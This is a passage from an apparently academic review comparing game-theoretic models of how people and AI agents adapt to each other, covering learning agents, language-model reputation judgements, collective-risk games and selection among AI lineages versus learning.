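Three smaller models are closer to the games in the experiments. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) had Q-learning agents play against simulated people. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) had language models decide who has a good reputation. In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) put simulated people in teams with fixed agents.

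| Model | How people change | How AI changes | What comes from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Zhao | By selection, once a generation | By selection, every few months | None of the key parameters |
| Waldner and colleagues | Most learn every round | Learns every round | People's attitudes to gains, losses and risk |
| Pires and colleagues | Copy higher earners after reputations settle | Doesn't change | The language models' judgements |
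| Terrucha and colleagues | Copy higher earners | Doesn't change | Nothing |

Waldner and colleagues simulate people who follow prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. These simulated people judge each result against a reference point, such as their recent earnings. With the usual parameters, a gain of 10 counts as 7.6 and a loss of 10 as −17.1. The program and the simulated person both learn at a rate of 0.01 for 50,000 rounds. An estimate therefore needs about 69 updates to move halfway to a new value, while the reference point moves halfway in about 14 rounds.

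Neither the program nor the people had a consistent advantage, although loss aversion might seem to make people easy to exploit. Both settled on defection in the prisoner's dilemma, even when they could remember the last two rounds. The people who learned did better than the program in one version of matching pennies and worse in a game where both players want to meet but prefer different places.

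In that meeting game and in chicken, the opponent that did best against a learner was a simulated person who didn't learn. This person knew the payoffs, assumed that the other player would give way, and insisted on the better outcome, and the learners gave way. But when two such people played chicken, they crashed in every round. A player that doesn't adapt can get the outcome it prefers from one that does, much as a receiver who outlasts a learning proposer gets the higher offer.

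Pires and colleagues showed 21 language models, all from early 2025 or before, 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. Nearly all the models approved of helping people with good reputations and disapproved of refusing to help them. The models disagreed about how to judge the same actions toward people with bad reputations. These disagreements greatly affected how often 100 simulated people helped each other when they used the models' verdicts to decide whom to help. The table shows how often they helped when everyone shared the same opinions and the recipient gained five times what the helper gave up.

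| Rule for judging someone who meets a person with a bad reputation | People helped |
|---|---|
| Refusing is good, helping is bad | 96% |
| Both are good | 75% |
| Helping is good, refusing is bad | 51% |
| Both are bad | 24% |

Most of the models fell between the rules that gave 51% and 75%. Only Llama 3.3 came close to the best rule, and Llama's rule produced almost no helping when people formed private opinions that could differ. When Pires and colleagues told some models to judge in a way that would maximise cooperation, those models moved towards the 51% rule, which holds up better when opinions differ but does worse than the first two rules when everyone agrees.

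The simulation assumes that everybody consults the same model and fully accepts its verdicts, and that reputations settle before anybody changes strategy. If people ignored some verdicts, or changed their behaviour while reputations were still spreading, the percentages could be quite different.

Terrucha and colleagues used a one-round version of the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues gave to language models. A group of six reaches the target if at least three members contribute a tenth of their money. Some members are agents that contribute with a fixed probability. With three agents and three people, the equations treat the agents as a block that either all contribute or all don't. If the other two people contribute, the third gains by contributing only when

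(1 − probability that the agents contribute) × risk > 0.1.

At 90% risk, this fails once the agents contribute more than about 89% of the time. In the simulations, people stopped contributing well before that point, because one person's contribution is wasted unless the other two also contribute. At high risk, people contributed a lot when the agents seldom did and very little when the agents usually did. When the agents contributed at intermediate rates, people cut their contributions too early and more groups failed.

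Helpful agents can replace human cooperation instead of encouraging it. Adding agents raised the success rate when the risk was low, or when there were too few people to reach the target alone. When the risk was high and the people could have reached the target without agents, adding cooperative agents sometimes lowered the success rate.

### From lineages to offers

Nobody has yet fitted either two-sided model, Lo and Zhao's or Waldner and colleagues', to data on people and AI changing together. Lo and Zhao's thresholds concern the replication of AI lineages, which is a different process from an agent adjusting its offer, so they don't necessarily predict how an agent will treat the people it bargains with.

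There is a reasonable case for the comparison. In both settings, treating people well has to bring a greater reward than treating them badly, which requires people to respond differently to the two. People also have less influence in both settings over a party that doesn't need them. In the experiment that CORE Econ describes, proposers could succeed with lower offers when two receivers competed, because they no longer needed either one in particular. An AI lineage that can restore itself is in a similar position. Some AI systems also go through real selection, because users abandon models and companies retire them.

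Lineages can also learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, compares selection among fixed lineages with learning that copies inherit. Suppose an action's success rate rises from 30% to 60%. If one instance in a thousand already behaves in the best way for the new conditions, selection alone needs about 36 generations to make that behaviour as common as the old one. A lineage that learns, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation, closes nearly 90% of the gap in ten. But the paper assumes that learning moves towards the behaviour that is best for the lineage. That assumption is in doubt, so the comparison doesn't show that learning and selection lead to the same behaviour.

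The main argument against the comparison is that selection and learning can favour different behaviour even when the payoffs are identical. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes copies of an agent that choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, and copies that choose the unrewarded option leave no successors. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But its lineage grows fastest if 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose the rule, although copies then succeed only 68% of the time on average.

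The same thing can happen in the ultimatum game with offers of 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose that all receivers are strict together in 30% of periods and lenient together in the rest, without any warning. An agent that learns from its average earnings will offer 0.1, because that earns 0.63 on average and offering 0.5 earns only 0.5. But if proposers multiply in proportion to what they keep, a lineage that always offers 0.1 dies out in the first strict period, and the fastest-growing lineage makes the higher offer 67.5% of the time. Selection favours this generosity only because all receivers turn strict at once. If each were strict or lenient independently of the others, selection would favour the low offer too. An agent that maximises its average earnings has no reason to insure against the shared risk.

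Lo and Zhao's model is more useful for studying which AI systems companies and users will keep running than for predicting the next offer in a negotiation. Han and colleagues list how to connect short experiments to long-run population models as an open question. Researchers could study it by following the same customers through several versions of an agent and recording how often the customers refuse its offers, how the offers change, and which versions the company keeps.
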